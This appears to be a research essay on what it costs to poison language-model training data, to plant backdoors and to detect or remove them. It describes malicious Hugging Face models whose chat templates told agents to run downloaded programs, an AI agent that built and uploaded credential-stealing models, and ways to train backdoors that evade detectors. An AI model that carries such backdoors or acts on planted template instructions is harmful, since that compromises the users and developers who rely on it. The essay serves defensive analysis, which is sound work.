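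The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, edited a false claim into GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI". The altered model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril changed the parameters directly, without poisoned data, and asking the relevant question was enough to produce the false answer.

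An altered model no longer looks unusual on a model-sharing site. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels such as "uncensored", which means that someone has removed the safety training. People who want these models can't get them from the original developer, so they are used to downloading from strangers.

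### Malicious models on Hugging Face in November 2026

Two attackers took advantage of that demand in November. On the 26th, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project and found five malicious ones from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five were in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. According to Faisal (*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026), Hugging Face had 226,310 repositories in that format, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

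Two of the models contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The other three contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a program. These were in the chat template, a short script that formats each conversation before the model reads it. Neither attacker trained a backdoor into the parameters.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and downloading did no harm by itself, although the report's title calls these "victims". The trojan ran only if the user copied a command from the model's reply and ran it, and the template instructions worked only with an agent that had permission to run commands.

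The attacker behind the trojan seems to have found an audience at once, with a fashionable label and without first building a reputation. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the account was new and created its repositories on 22 November. Its two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads in five days at most, though some of these may have been automated or the attacker's own.

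KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that a copy of one malicious file was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Removing the files also doesn't protect people who have already downloaded them.

In a separate case that week, an AI agent did most of the attacker's work. The security company JFrog reported that an agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built and published a fake Llama model on 24 November (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The agent ran it on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and leaked its own credentials. Five hours later it published a second model, which had no parameters and drew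 no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victims and couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

The agent was clumsy, but it got two malicious models onto the hub in an afternoon. Skilled labour was the largest item in the 250-document budget. If agents can also do that work, the cost of planting a learned backdoor falls along with the cost of malware.

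### Malware or a learned backdoor

Criminals were putting malicious code in model files before 2026. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models, found by the security company ReversingLabs, that gave attackers remote access to the computers that loaded them. No comparable case of a criminal using a learned backdoor is known, and one explanation is that malware is more worthwhile for criminals.

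A learned backdoor is less attractive to attackers than malware because its payoff is less certain, even though fine-tuning a backdoored model costs only a few dollars. Malware can steal passwords and cryptocurrency as soon as it runs, while a learned backdoor benefits the attacker only if the victim uses the model for something valuable, the trigger comes up, and the model then does what the attacker wanted.

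To compare the two attacks with invented numbers, suppose 2,000 people download a model and each infected machine is worth $50 to the attacker. If the model carries malware and 1% of them run it, the attacker gets 20 machines, worth $1,000. If it has a learned backdoor instead, suppose 5% use the model as an agent that can run commands, a tenth of those encounter the trigger, and the model then issues the command half the time. The attacker gets five machines, worth $250. But if half of the downloaders ran agents, the backdoor would yield 50 machines, worth $2,500. Which attack earns more therefore depends on how people use models, and that is changing quickly.

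Even against agents, a criminal may not need to train anything. Hu and colleagues did a great deal of pretraining to produce an agent that would run an attacker's command. Whoever altered the chat templates of the three models sought the same result with a few lines of text. As long as many users accept whatever template comes with a model, training a backdoor for this purpose is mostly wasted effort.

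However, malware can substitute for poisoning only where the attacker controls the file. A poisoned example in an instruction dataset is just text, so training on it won't infect the developer's computer. To corrupt a model that a company builds and keeps on its own servers, an attacker has to get the behaviour into the training data or break in.

Learned backdoors also last longer. Düzgün's scanning tool can rebuild a clean model file by removing the hidden program and the bad template, but it leaves the parameters unchanged, so a learned backdoor would remain. Tests for learned backdoors exist but cost much more than a file scan. A thief who already has the passwords can tolerate discovery after five days, but a government that wants a rival's software to fail in a crisis needs the backdoor to still be there when the crisis comes, so it has more reason to pay for one that survives inspection.

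This difference in visibility weakens the evidence from the scan. Düzgün checked the files for suspicious templates and extra data, and neither check could reveal a backdoor in the parameters. The scan found five cases of malware and no learned backdoors among 3.27 million repositories, but one would expect the same result even if a hundred of them contained learned backdoors.

If hubs get better at blocking malicious files, some attackers may switch to learned backdoors. Password thieves probably won't, because they don't need model hubs. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a criminal who spread malware through an ordinary JavaScript package. The attack involved no models and used Hugging Face only as free storage for the malware and the stolen data.

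## What it costs to keep poison out of training data

The cheapest defences cost almost nothing, but each blocks only one route by which poison can enter training data. Screening all the data costs more, though less than the size of the datasets would suggest. The harder problem is that nobody knows how much poison the screening would catch.

### Hashes and snapshot timing

Carlini and colleagues suggested a low-overhead fix for each of their two attacks. To protect against attackers who buy up domains, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so the downloader can discard any image whose hash no longer matches. The recommended hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for all 400 million images in LAION-400M take up about 13 gigabytes.

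Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted these checks after the researchers contacted the maintainers. Two older sets of face photographs already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each set, only one could check them. The researchers therefore added a check to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the download requests they had logged, but users have to turn it on. The paper does not list COYO-700M, one of the two datasets in the $60 estimate, as having hashes.

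The main drawback of checking images against hashes is lost data, because the check rejects harmless edits as well as attacks. Website owners often crop, resize and re-encode pictures, which changes their hashes. The researchers compared the original images from a 2018 dataset with what was at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. If an attacker had controlled 0.01% of the 2.9 million, the check would have thrown away about 6,200 harmless images for each poisoned one. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small edits, but attackers can make images that get past them.

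Wikipedia could defend against timed edits by making the timing less useful. If it copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, a bad edit would have to stay up all day to be sure of inclusion. Because moderators take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, Carlini and colleagues estimate that 89.5% of articles would be safe. Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy the articles, wait a day, and then apply any corrections trusted moderators had made since. Volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting would leave a fifth as much of it in the copy.

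Either change has little drawback beyond a day's delay, but it's hard to say how much random ordering would help. It would still let through 10.5% of bad edits. The paper's estimate for the existing system is 6.5%, but that is deliberately low. The true figure could be as high as about 32%, because that share of reversions take more than an hour, and an attacker can time an edit to within roughly an hour. Random ordering might therefore cut the share of bad edits that get through by about two-thirds, or not at all. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

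### Choosing sources

Neither fix works for Common Crawl. Nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare it with, nobody moderates it, and a page can change completely for innocent reasons. Hu and colleagues advise developers to prefer trusted sources and to give anonymous web text less weight, which signed provenance records would make easier. But this means giving up text, and a developer who trusted only moderated sources would have very little left. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

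Narrower exclusions discard less data. A developer could drop every page with a comment section and lose only 3.4% of the crawl. This would block the poisoning route that Graf and colleagues studied, at least on sites whose comment software the developer can recognise.

Developers can also block sites that are known to serve junk to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends using public discussions to identify them, because its researchers found three such sites in Common Crawl by reading Reddit. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct junk documents from those three sites, but 4,353 from two others that no post in the Reddit data named. A blocklist built from those posts would therefore have missed 88.5% of these documents.

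A more drastic choice is to train on text written by a model. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that producing one such corpus took 6,144.6 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $18,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour. Development took another 9,900 hours, and neither figure includes the charges for a commercial model that helped prepare the process. The developer then has to trust the models that write the text and the material they work from.

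### Deduplication

Developers already remove duplicate documents because training on repeated text is wasteful, so any protection this gives against poisoning is free. Even the full cost is modest. For an Arabic language model, deduplicating 21 Common Crawl snapshots, sorting them by language and filtering them for quality took 381 hours on 768 processor cores, according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*. At an illustrative 4 cents per core-hour, that is about $11,700.

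Deduplication does little against poison, however. Graf and colleagues added it to their simulation, and just as many planted comments survived. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, deduplication reduced 179 pages captured from one home-made crawler trap to 55, but removed only 16 of 525 captures from two other tools, which generate fresh text. Generating varied text for 250 documents would cost an attacker about $4 at the price assumed earlier.

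### The price of reading everything

A classifier, a small model that scores each document, can screen a whole corpus with little compute. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, developers ran a quality classifier over 6.5 billion web documents in about 2,800 GPU-hours. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain slightly fewer documents, about 6 billion, if they averaged 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned documents did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

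*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented screening for one kind of unwanted content, though it targeted biology text that might help someone make a weapon rather than poisoned data. A search of 550 billion tokens first picked out documents with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A classifier then checked only those documents, about 8% of the total. The run took a day and a half on 80 H100s. Including building the classifier, the filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

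Large language models can make subtler judgements but cost far more. For *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), linguists paid OpenAI about $104 to have GPT-5 classify 143,933 short passages. The work used 17.4 million tokens, at about $6 per million.

The table scales these costs to 10 trillion tokens. The rates of $3 per chip-hour and $0.05 per million tokens are illustrative, as are the reviewers' speed and pay.

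| Method | Basis | Cost for 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | *Gaperon*, at $3 per chip-hour | $7,700 |
| Word list, then classifier | O'Brien and colleagues, at $3 per chip-hour | $157,000 |
| Mid-range assumption | $0.05 per million tokens | $500,000 |
| Large language model | *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* | $60 million |
| Human reviewers | One minute per document at $20 an hour | $2 billion |

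For a company training a frontier model, $500,000 is a small expense. A university group might be unable to afford it, but would rarely train on 10 trillion tokens.

### How much poison a filter has to catch

Suppose that an attack fails if no more than 100 poisoned documents reach training, as the gibberish backdoor did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker gets N documents as far as the filter, and the filter's recall is r, then N(1 − r) of them survive. To stop the attack, the filter needs

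r ≥ 1 − 100/N

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need "near-perfect recall" because attacks need so little poison. I don't think this follows for the smallest attacks, since a filter that misses 40% of poisoned documents would still stop an attacker who planted only 250. Recall has to be nearly perfect when the attacker plants many times more documents than the attack needs.

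Filtering doesn't seem to have to catch every poisoned example to stop the paper's own backdoor either, since the rare-string version almost stopped working with 90% less poison. But a frontier model might learn the backdoor from less poison.

A filter also makes the attacker do more work. If it catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to survive has to get 2,500 to the filter. Through web comments, that takes about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000, which raises the cost from $1,900 to $19,000 at the illustrative price of one cent per attempt. An attacker who can upload files directly to a dataset just needs ten times as much text, which costs $42 instead of $4.20.

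### What filters catch now

The quality filters that developers already use are close to useless against poison, both in web comments and in other data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran three published sets of poisoned data, and clean versions of the same data, through several of these filters. The shares of poisoned and clean data that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more of the poisoned data passed.

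The study also tested Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. About two-thirds of the code samples the researchers checked by hand had a defect, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. One set of text filters passed only 13.0% of the service's writing, but it passed only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, so it was evidently rejecting text for its style.

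Filters designed to find poison can do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for captioned images that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets, and at least 90% in each. It also wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The best earlier filter in the comparison caught 46.9% of the poison and wrongly removed 23.0% of the clean examples. If a filter could also catch 98.4% of poisoned web text, an attacker would have to get about 6,250 poisoned documents as far as the filter for 100 to get past it.

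There is little reason yet to expect data filtering to catch poison reliably. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on fine-tuning data whose poisoned examples looked like ordinary ones. The detectors caught at most 40% of the poisoned examples, and the judge caught about 4%. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that one kind of fine-tuning poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

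Average recall can also mislead, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other. A filter with 90% average recall might catch all of the poison in nine campaigns and none in the tenth. Using the average in the formula can therefore make a developer overconfident, because the filter's protection depends on its recall against the campaign the developer actually faces.

### False alarms and human review

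A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would flag about 6 million of them in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, it would have flagged about 24,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

The developer can discard every flagged document. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that the quality filters behind two popular datasets already remove 90% of the data. Losing another 0.1% would hardly matter. A false-positive rate of 5.4%, like *TraceGuard*'s, would be a more serious loss, at about 320 million documents. Su and colleagues warn that heavy filtering already leaves too little text for the longest training runs.

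Catching more of the unwanted text generally means discarding more good text. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the target documents in tests, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model by removing the 20% of tokens that a classifier ranked as most medical, although their tests counted only the top 5% as medical. Both teams knew what subject they were looking for, but a developer screening for poison usually doesn't know what the poison will be about.

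At the rates in the table, human reviewers could check the 6 million flagged documents for about $2 million. Reading 100,000 documents chosen at random would cost about $33,000, but would have only a 0.4% chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

It may still be worth paying people to check data when the judgement is difficult. Three researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain samples for errors, and their agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to read in full, at about $3,300 for 10,000 examples. However, reviewers can only remove poison that looks wrong.

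### Sharing a screened corpus

Many developers start from the same public text, so one careful screening could serve all of them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a free corpus of 15 trillion tokens taken from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. At $0.05 per million tokens, screening all of it would cost $750,000. Fifty developers working separately would spend $37.5 million in total, but if they shared one screening, each would pay $15,000. Letting another developer use the result would add almost nothing to the cost.

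Sharing also lets developers afford better methods. Screening the whole corpus with a language model at $6 per million tokens would cost $90 million, far too much for most developers, but screening only the most suspicious 1% would cost $900,000, or $18,000 for each of 50 developers.

The drawback of a shared filter is that every developer inherits its mistakes. Poison that gets past it reaches 50 models instead of one, which makes the attack more valuable. If the filter's code is public, the attacker can also practise on it. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a second, private filter. Two filters that each caught 90% of the poison would together catch 99% if their misses were unrelated, but the misses would probably overlap because developers tend to build filters in similar ways.

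### Training settings that demand more poison

Another approach is to assume that some poison will get through and train the model so that a backdoor needs more of it. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) first measure how vulnerable a training process is. They plant a test backdoor that is easier to learn than any realistic one, then find the smallest share of poisoned data at which the model suddenly learns it. A realistic backdoor should need at least that much.

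Developers already try many training settings, such as how quickly the model learns, to find the most accurate combination. Mithridates extends that search to test for resistance to poisoning as well, so that developers can choose settings that do well on both. On several image and text tasks, this meant an attacker had to control three to five times as much data, with a slight loss of accuracy. The method requires extra test runs but no change to the training process itself. One of the other defences that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list slows training by a factor of 3 to 12.

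They argue that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the amount of data the attacker controls, because each additional account takes work to create and keep hidden. If so, the attack becomes three to five times as expensive. The illustrative 250-document budget rises by only 17% to 34%, from about $22,300 to between $26,100 and $29,900, because most of the money goes on labour and a rehearsal, and only the text and placement costs are multiplied by three to five.

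The experiments used models that sort inputs into categories, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to chatbots. Training settings seem to matter for language models too, since the strongest poison in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments could fail under one training method and work under another. For pretraining, a developer would have to choose the settings using small models, and nobody seems to have tested whether the resistance would carry over to a large one.

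### Certified defences

Filters and training settings have only been shown to work against the attacks they were tested on. A certified defence comes with a proof that no poison within a stated limit can change a particular answer.

One simple design relies on voting. The developer divides the training data into many separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the most popular answer. Each poisoned document falls into one part, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then m poisoned documents can't change the result as long as

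2m < n₁ − n₂

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300, for example, up to 199 poisoned documents can't change the answer. This guarantee covers only that answer, and it doesn't mean the answer is correct or the data is clean. With 200 poisoned documents there is no guarantee, although a real attack of that size might well fail.

Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among them leaves about 20 billion each, which by the usual rule is enough for a model with only 1 billion parameters. The total training cost need not rise, but the developer has to run all 501 weak models for every answer. RAB, another certified method on Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's list, needs 1,000 models. These requirements rule out this kind of protection for a commercial chatbot. Defending against larger attacks this way is hopeless,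 since covering poison that made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 6 million documents, would take some 12 million models.

This defense is more promising for fine-tuning, at least for jobs with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting customer complaints. Protecting against 90 poisoned examples requires at least 181 fine-tuned models, but protecting against five requires only 11. At $3 to $5 per run, as in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, training 11 models would cost $33 to $55, though each answer would then cost 11 times as much to produce. An attacker who has paid for a search to find five unusually effective examples gains no advantage against this defense, because the proof holds for any five examples.

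## What it costs to find a backdoor in a finished model and limit its harm

Some poison will probably get past any filter a developer can afford, so it makes sense to check the finished model too. Ordinary tests are poor at this because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, there are about 10¹⁴ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million of them at random would have roughly a one in 120 million chance of hitting the right one.

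General benchmarks don't help much with finding backdoors either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and ran four standard benchmarks on them. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. The researchers suggest watching for such shifts, but only someone who has the unpoisoned version of the model can see them.

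### Searching for the trigger

The ToxScreen collection is the broadest test so far of whether a defender can recover a trigger. It uses six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor is designed to do one of four things: stop the model refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful prompts as safe, make its answers strongly negative, or make it negative about one named person. In most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Not every backdoor worked well. The most effective one for negative answers worked on 83% of triggered prompts in the smallest model but only 8% in the largest.

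The defender in this study has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Hughes and colleagues tried four ways of finding the trigger. Three edit a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves, using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the prompt would affect the output. None of these three recovered a trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

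The fourth method adds each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 prompts and counts how often the model misbehaves. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

Those results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Some of the first-place rankings also mean little. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In two others, so many random tokens worked that the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. A second measurement, of how closely the behaviour depends on the model's parameters for a given input, removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the triggers. That is promising, but the paper gives a threshold of 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the measurement needs to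 be tested on new models.

A look-up of this size takes 3.6 million responses. If each uses 100 tokens, including the prompt, it costs about $18 at the illustrative price of $0.05 per million tokens. Trying every pair of tokens would cost 24,000 times as much, or about $430,000.

A search can avoid most of that expense by building the phrase one token at a time and keeping only the best candidates. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method, keeping ten candidates at each step, on a backdoor that makes a model write summaries up to seven times longer than the user asked for, which costs the user money. Their search also penalises words that openly ask for a long answer, such as "detailed", since these lengthen any model's output.

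The search flagged 193 of 200 poisoned models and 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged 66 of the clean ones. One pass through the vocabulary took 7 to 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip, and a full check for a three-token trigger takes the equivalent of about 261 passes. Most of these are used to calibrate the test on ten clean and poisoned variants of the suspect model, which the defender has to make. A full check therefore takes 30 to 87 chip-hours, or $90 to $260 at an illustrative $3 an hour. The defender also has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Checking for 20 kinds would cost $1,800 to $5,200 if each took as long.

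Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner can find a backdoor without prior knowledge of the behaviour it triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of memorised training data, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them has an unusual effect on the model. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The largest had 14 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it isn't designed for triggers that vary in wording or position.

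### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A defender who has the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned can examine only what the fine-tuning changed, which can be very cheap. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested two versions of this approach on a 270-million-parameter model that writes code, with a backdoor that made the code send its web requests to the wrong address.

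In one version, both models process six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the words to which the fine-tuned model gives a much higher probability than the original does. None of these tasks contains the trigger, but the backdoor slightly affects ordinary behaviour too, making the wrong address a little more likely. In the other version, a script uses only the parameters to work out which words the fine-tuning affected most. In both, a large language model then reads the resulting page, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and judges whether anything else has changed.

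Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for poison that has no trigger phrase and acts whenever the model does a particular task, such as writing a verse. Their method ranks 141 tasks by how much the new model's predictions differ from the old one's. It then samples answers on the top three tasks and looks for content that recurs in the new model's answers but never appears in the old one's. Khilar used the parameters to look for the trigger itself, by measuring which token the early layers had become unusually sensitive to.

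The table assumes $3 per chip-hour and $10 per million tokens for the reviewing model, both illustrative.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one check | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs (Bulut) | Word probabilities from both models | 9 cents, plus 12 short runs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 240 |
| Comparing parameters (Bulut) | Parameters of both models | 9 cents | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
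| Comparing tasks (Sun and colleagues) | Outputs of both models | About 70 cents, plus the ranking | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Reading the trigger from parameters (Khilar) | Parameters of both models | Negligible | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

The first row is the strongest result from late 2026 with a useful measure of false alarms. The 56 of 108 in the third row understates how well detection worked, because about half of the 108 attacks had largely failed. Sun and colleagues caught 45 of the 53 attacks that affected at least 60% of the answers.

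The table leaves out the clean fine-tuned models that the defender needs to know what a normal change looks like. Khilar needed about five, and Bulut used 52 to compare parameters. At $3 to $5 each, as in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, five models would cost $15 to $25 and 52 would cost $156 to $260. The defender can reuse them for every later model built on the same original.

These methods work best on the kinds of poison they were built to catch. Comparing parameters caught none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and two of 16 harmful backdoors whose types another language model had proposed. It also caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, though comparing outputs caught 41. Sun and colleagues' method works reliably only if the poisoned task is on its list. When they removed that task, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Searching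 all 141 tasks instead of the top three doesn't solve the problem, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models as poisoned.

Low false-alarm rates matter because backdoors are probably rare. If one in 1,000 fine-tuned models had a backdoor, comparing outputs would raise about four false alarms for each backdoor it caught, and comparing parameters would raise about 26. Across the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face, even comparing outputs would flag more than 13,000 clean models that someone would have to investigate.

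### Tests on other people's models

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves, which may be easier to find than those planted by others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its detector on eight backdoored models, four of which other people had built. The detector examines activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text, across hundreds of groups of prompts on different topics. It separated all eight backdoored models from harmless ones.

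The detector also reacted to prompts that only resembled the trigger. One backdoor activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the detector flagged ordinary questions about Harry Potter as well as obsessions with other fictional series. A defender may therefore only need to test a prompt close to the trigger. Eight models are too few to say how often this would work.

Bulut describes a test by another team in which two leading language models inspected 103 public models that nobody had altered for the experiment. One flagged two models. The other flagged only one but gave no verdict on the remaining 102, so its result is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) took between 7 and 146 seconds per model and correctly identified four of five backdoored ones. But it also marked all 17 clean models "suspicious",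 so a user would still have to check each of those some other way.

### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train the model to evade it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor. Khilar added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. The detector then missed both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. Both still worked on every triggered prompt, and the model was as accurate as before on prompts without the trigger.

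*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same five backdoors and on versions trained to evade those methods. The best method converts the changes in the model's parameters into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor was in the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this isn't a detection rate.

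Their experiments with evasion are more informative. Training a model to behave like the original on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or activations, but not from those that compare parameters. Reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change what it computes, hid the backdoor from the parameter methods but not from the others. No method resisted both tricks, but running one of each kind costs little more than running one alone and would force an attacker to use both. Bulut's comparison of outputs also relies on the backdoor changing how the model responds to ordinary prompts, so the first trick would probably work against it too, but Bulut didn't test attackers who try to avoid detection.

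Hiding a backdoor can take more computing and make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to match the original on clean prompts, which roughly doubled the computing the attacker needed. The method worked fairly well for backdoors that made answers negative. For backdoors that stop refusals, average success fell to about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the disguise.

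In theory, an attacker can do better still. Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the altered model from an honest one. Writing M′ for the altered model, M for the honest one and D for any such test, this means that

|Pr[D(M′) = 1] − Pr[D(M) = 1]| is negligible

where D = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. Khilar summarises the main proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two simple types of two-layer network, even if the defender can read every parameter. The proof assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Other researchers have extended the result to some image models, and to a class of deeper networks in which not even unlimited computing would help.

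All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the model's parameters directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned text must rely on ordinary training to teach the model the trigger. Kaneko, whom Khilar cites, argues that this limits the attacker, because a defender with the parameters can reconstruct any trigger that training can teach. If that is right, the impossibility results are a reason to worry about models that strangers upload to a hub, but not about poisoned web comments in a developer's own training data. The results also don't cover the large language models behind chatbots, and even if a defender could reconstruct a trigger, that doesn't show how much doing so would cost.

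### Removing a backdoor by further training

Removing a backdoor takes little data and training, and works well once the defender has found the trigger. Li and colleagues added the triggers their search had found to clean examples with normal answers (150 short and 150 long), then briefly fine-tuned the models on them. Before the fine-tuning, the real trigger made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long. Afterwards, they were at most 14% longer than normal. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a trigger in a similar way on models that fill in missing words in any order, and cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

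A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to change the model more broadly, which can damage it. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a method called CROW on backdoors that bias a model's opinions. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal values change more smoothly from one layer to the next. It weakened most of the backdoors but substantially lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, and the most effective of the negative biases largely survived. Some models with a planted positive bias ended up more negative than they had been before the attack. The computing costs only a few dollars for a model with 7 billion parameters, the size tested, so the main drawback is the lost ability.

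Deleting parts of the network has the same drawback. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the layers' other main components, the success rate of backdoors that stop refusals fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. Their success rate rose to between 61% and 81% with 90% of the network gone, even though the model by then scored no better than chance on the test.

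More specialised training may remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes one method that did, which disturbs a model's internal values to provoke misbehaviour and then trains the misbehaviour away. Defenders don't need to know the trigger to use it.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't easily tell whether the cleaning has worked. Researchers can test the model with the trigger they planted, but a company with a suspect model can only confirm that it still behaves well on ordinary prompts, as it did before the cleaning.

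### Using a model that may still have a backdoor

If a company can't be sure a model has no backdoor, it can limit the damage one could do. Suppose it spends $10,000 a month on computing for an AI agent and pays its engineers $75 an hour. The figures below are illustrative.

| Fallback | Assumption | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Second model alongside | Computing doubles | $120,000 |
| Monitoring the agent's actions | Computing rises by a tenth | $12,000 |
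| Restricting permissions | 40 hours to set up, then 2 hours a week for exceptions | $10,800 |
| Replacing the model | 200 hours of testing and adjustment | $15,000 |

Das and colleagues tested the first of these with CleanGen, a method that runs a trusted model next to the suspect one and compares the probability each gives to the next word. Where the suspect model's probability is much higher, CleanGen uses the trusted model's word instead. This suppressed the backdoors better than CROW and preserved the models' abilities, but keeping two models in memory doubled the computing. CleanGen only makes sense if the suspect model is better at something than the trusted one, since otherwise the company could use the trusted one alone. The two models may also share the backdoor if both were trained on the same poisoned web text.

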